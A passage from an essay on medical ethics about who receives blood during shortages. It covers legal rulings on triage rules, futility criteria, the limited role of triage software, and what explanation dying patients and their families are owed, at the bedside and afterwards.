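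The court did not decide whether the criteria were fair, or whether doctors make better decisions without them. Germany's states can pass similar rules, and disabled people must still have protection. Deutscher Behindertenrat's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025), a statement from an alliance of disability groups, warned that this protection could now depend on where a person lives. Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), from the doctors' professional body in Bremen, welcomed the ruling. Its title suggests that this was because the body values doctors' freedom to decide on treatment.

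That freedom belongs to the doctor and does not entitle the patient to an explanation. Her family can at least learn from a statute what the doctors had to consider, and then ask whether they considered it. Where no statute applies, the family has to rely on professional guidelines and whatever the doctors choose to tell them.

### Scores and software

Neither blood plan uses software to help choose between patients. The Canadian framework goes no further than linking to an online calculator for the MELD score. Researchers have built models that predict which injured patients will need a massive transfusion, but these models don't determine who should get blood, and their publication doesn't show that hospitals use them.

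Doctors have written rules for recognizing patients whom blood cannot save. *Traumatic Brain Injury as an Independent Predictor of Futility* describes one set, the STOP criteria, and reports that every patient who met them in the original study died. This does not prove that no such patient could survive. If 100 patients meet a rule and all die, the true survival rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Nearly half the patients in the STOP study also had brain injuries, which the criteria did not account for.

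A rule of this kind can also look right because doctors follow it. If they stop giving blood to every patient who meets its criteria, nearly all of them will die, and the records will seem to confirm the rule. *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* warns of such self-fulfilling prophecies and reports that doctors have not agreed on when to stop. A machine-learning model trained on the same records would reproduce the mistake.

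Software already helps set priorities elsewhere in emergency care. In England, staff answering 111 and 999 calls work through questions set by NHS Pathways, a program whose rules clinicians write. Some American emergency departments have used TriageGO, a machine-learning tool developed at Johns Hopkins University that suggests how urgent a case is, but a nurse makes the final choice. Rhein-Zeitung's *Neuer «Notfallwegweiser» für Patienten in dringenden Fällen* reports that Germany is reorganizing its emergency services around an initial assessment by telephone or at the hospital's front desk, but does not mention AI.

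These tools mostly affect how soon and where a patient sees a doctor. A wrong answer can be fatal, but staff can reassess a patient who gets worse in the waiting room, and nobody has decided that she should go without treatment. She has good reason to want a human who can change her priority, but her claim to have a human explain the software's first suggestion is weaker than the claim of a patient who will get no blood.

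### Whether speed removes the duty to explain

A doctor who is trying to stop a patient's bleeding has no duty to defend a national policy to her, because he can't do both at once and she might die while he talked. This is a good reason not to hold a hearing, but telling her that the last blood has gone to someone else takes only a few seconds, and another member of staff can do it while he works. The Canadian triage team is supposed to include a social worker, a chaplain and someone from palliative care.

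Those few seconds could also save her life. Suppose the triage team excludes her because it wrongly believes she is not on the transplant list. If somebody tells her the reason, she can correct the mistake in one sentence. The Canadian framework rules out appeals, but checking a fact is much quicker than reopening a judgment. The Pittsburgh policy made the same distinction for ventilators. Families could immediately appeal an initial ranking if they thought the team had miscalculated, but not because they disliked the rule.

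Even if the facts are right, she can act on what she hears. She might ask to speak to her daughter, or for more pain relief. Rubel and colleagues would add that she has an interest in knowing what is happening to her, whether or not she can do anything about it.

The most serious objection is that the news could be cruel. A frightened woman may not want to spend her last minutes thinking about the stranger who got the blood. Someone at the bedside can ask how much she wants to know, watch how she takes it and stop, all much better than a message on a screen can. There is therefore a very strong case here for a human to give the explanation, but only a weak one for that person to make the decision.

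### Whether it only postpones it

Many people can only receive an explanation later. The motorcyclist cannot hear one until he wakes up, and if he had been the patient who went without blood, his family might have reached the hospital after he died. They would want to know whether blood could have saved him, who decided to withhold it and why.

A later explanation depends on what was recorded at the time. The Canadian form has spaces for the patient's test results, any exclusion that applied, the family's concerns and the outcome after 24 hours, at discharge and after six months, but not for the tie-break. The woman met no exclusion, so unless somebody used the comments box, her file would show that she was eligible for blood and did not get it, but not why. Weeks later, the triage leader would have to rely on his memory of that night, and people often sincerely give reasons that did not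 produce their choices. Adding a line for the tie-break would largely solve this.

Hospitals can also look for better moments to talk to families. *Markers of Futile Resuscitation in Traumatic Hemorrhage* proposes "futility time-outs", pauses during a massive transfusion in which the team asks whether to continue. Someone could use such a pause to warn the family that the team may soon have to stop, so that relatives do not learn everything after the patient has died.

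A later explanation does not help a woman who is conscious but dies without knowing why nobody gave her blood. Her family has its own claim to the reason, but telling them the next day does not make up for leaving her to guess. If she can listen and wants to know, somebody has to tell her while she is alive.

Other parts of the explanation need to come before the emergency, because nobody can reconsider during a crisis whether a 35-year-old should have priority over a 52-year-old. People who object to that rule need to hear the reasons for it while the committee can still change it. *Revised french military transfusion doctrine for large-scale combat operations* likewise requires commanders and medical staff to have principles for allocating blood before casualties outnumber the available units.

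Some patients who die will have no relatives, and nobody will ask the hospital why they were not given blood. In Canada, copies of all the triage forms are supposed to go to a provincial committee for review once the shortage ends. For those patients, that review may be the only time anyone has to account for the decision.
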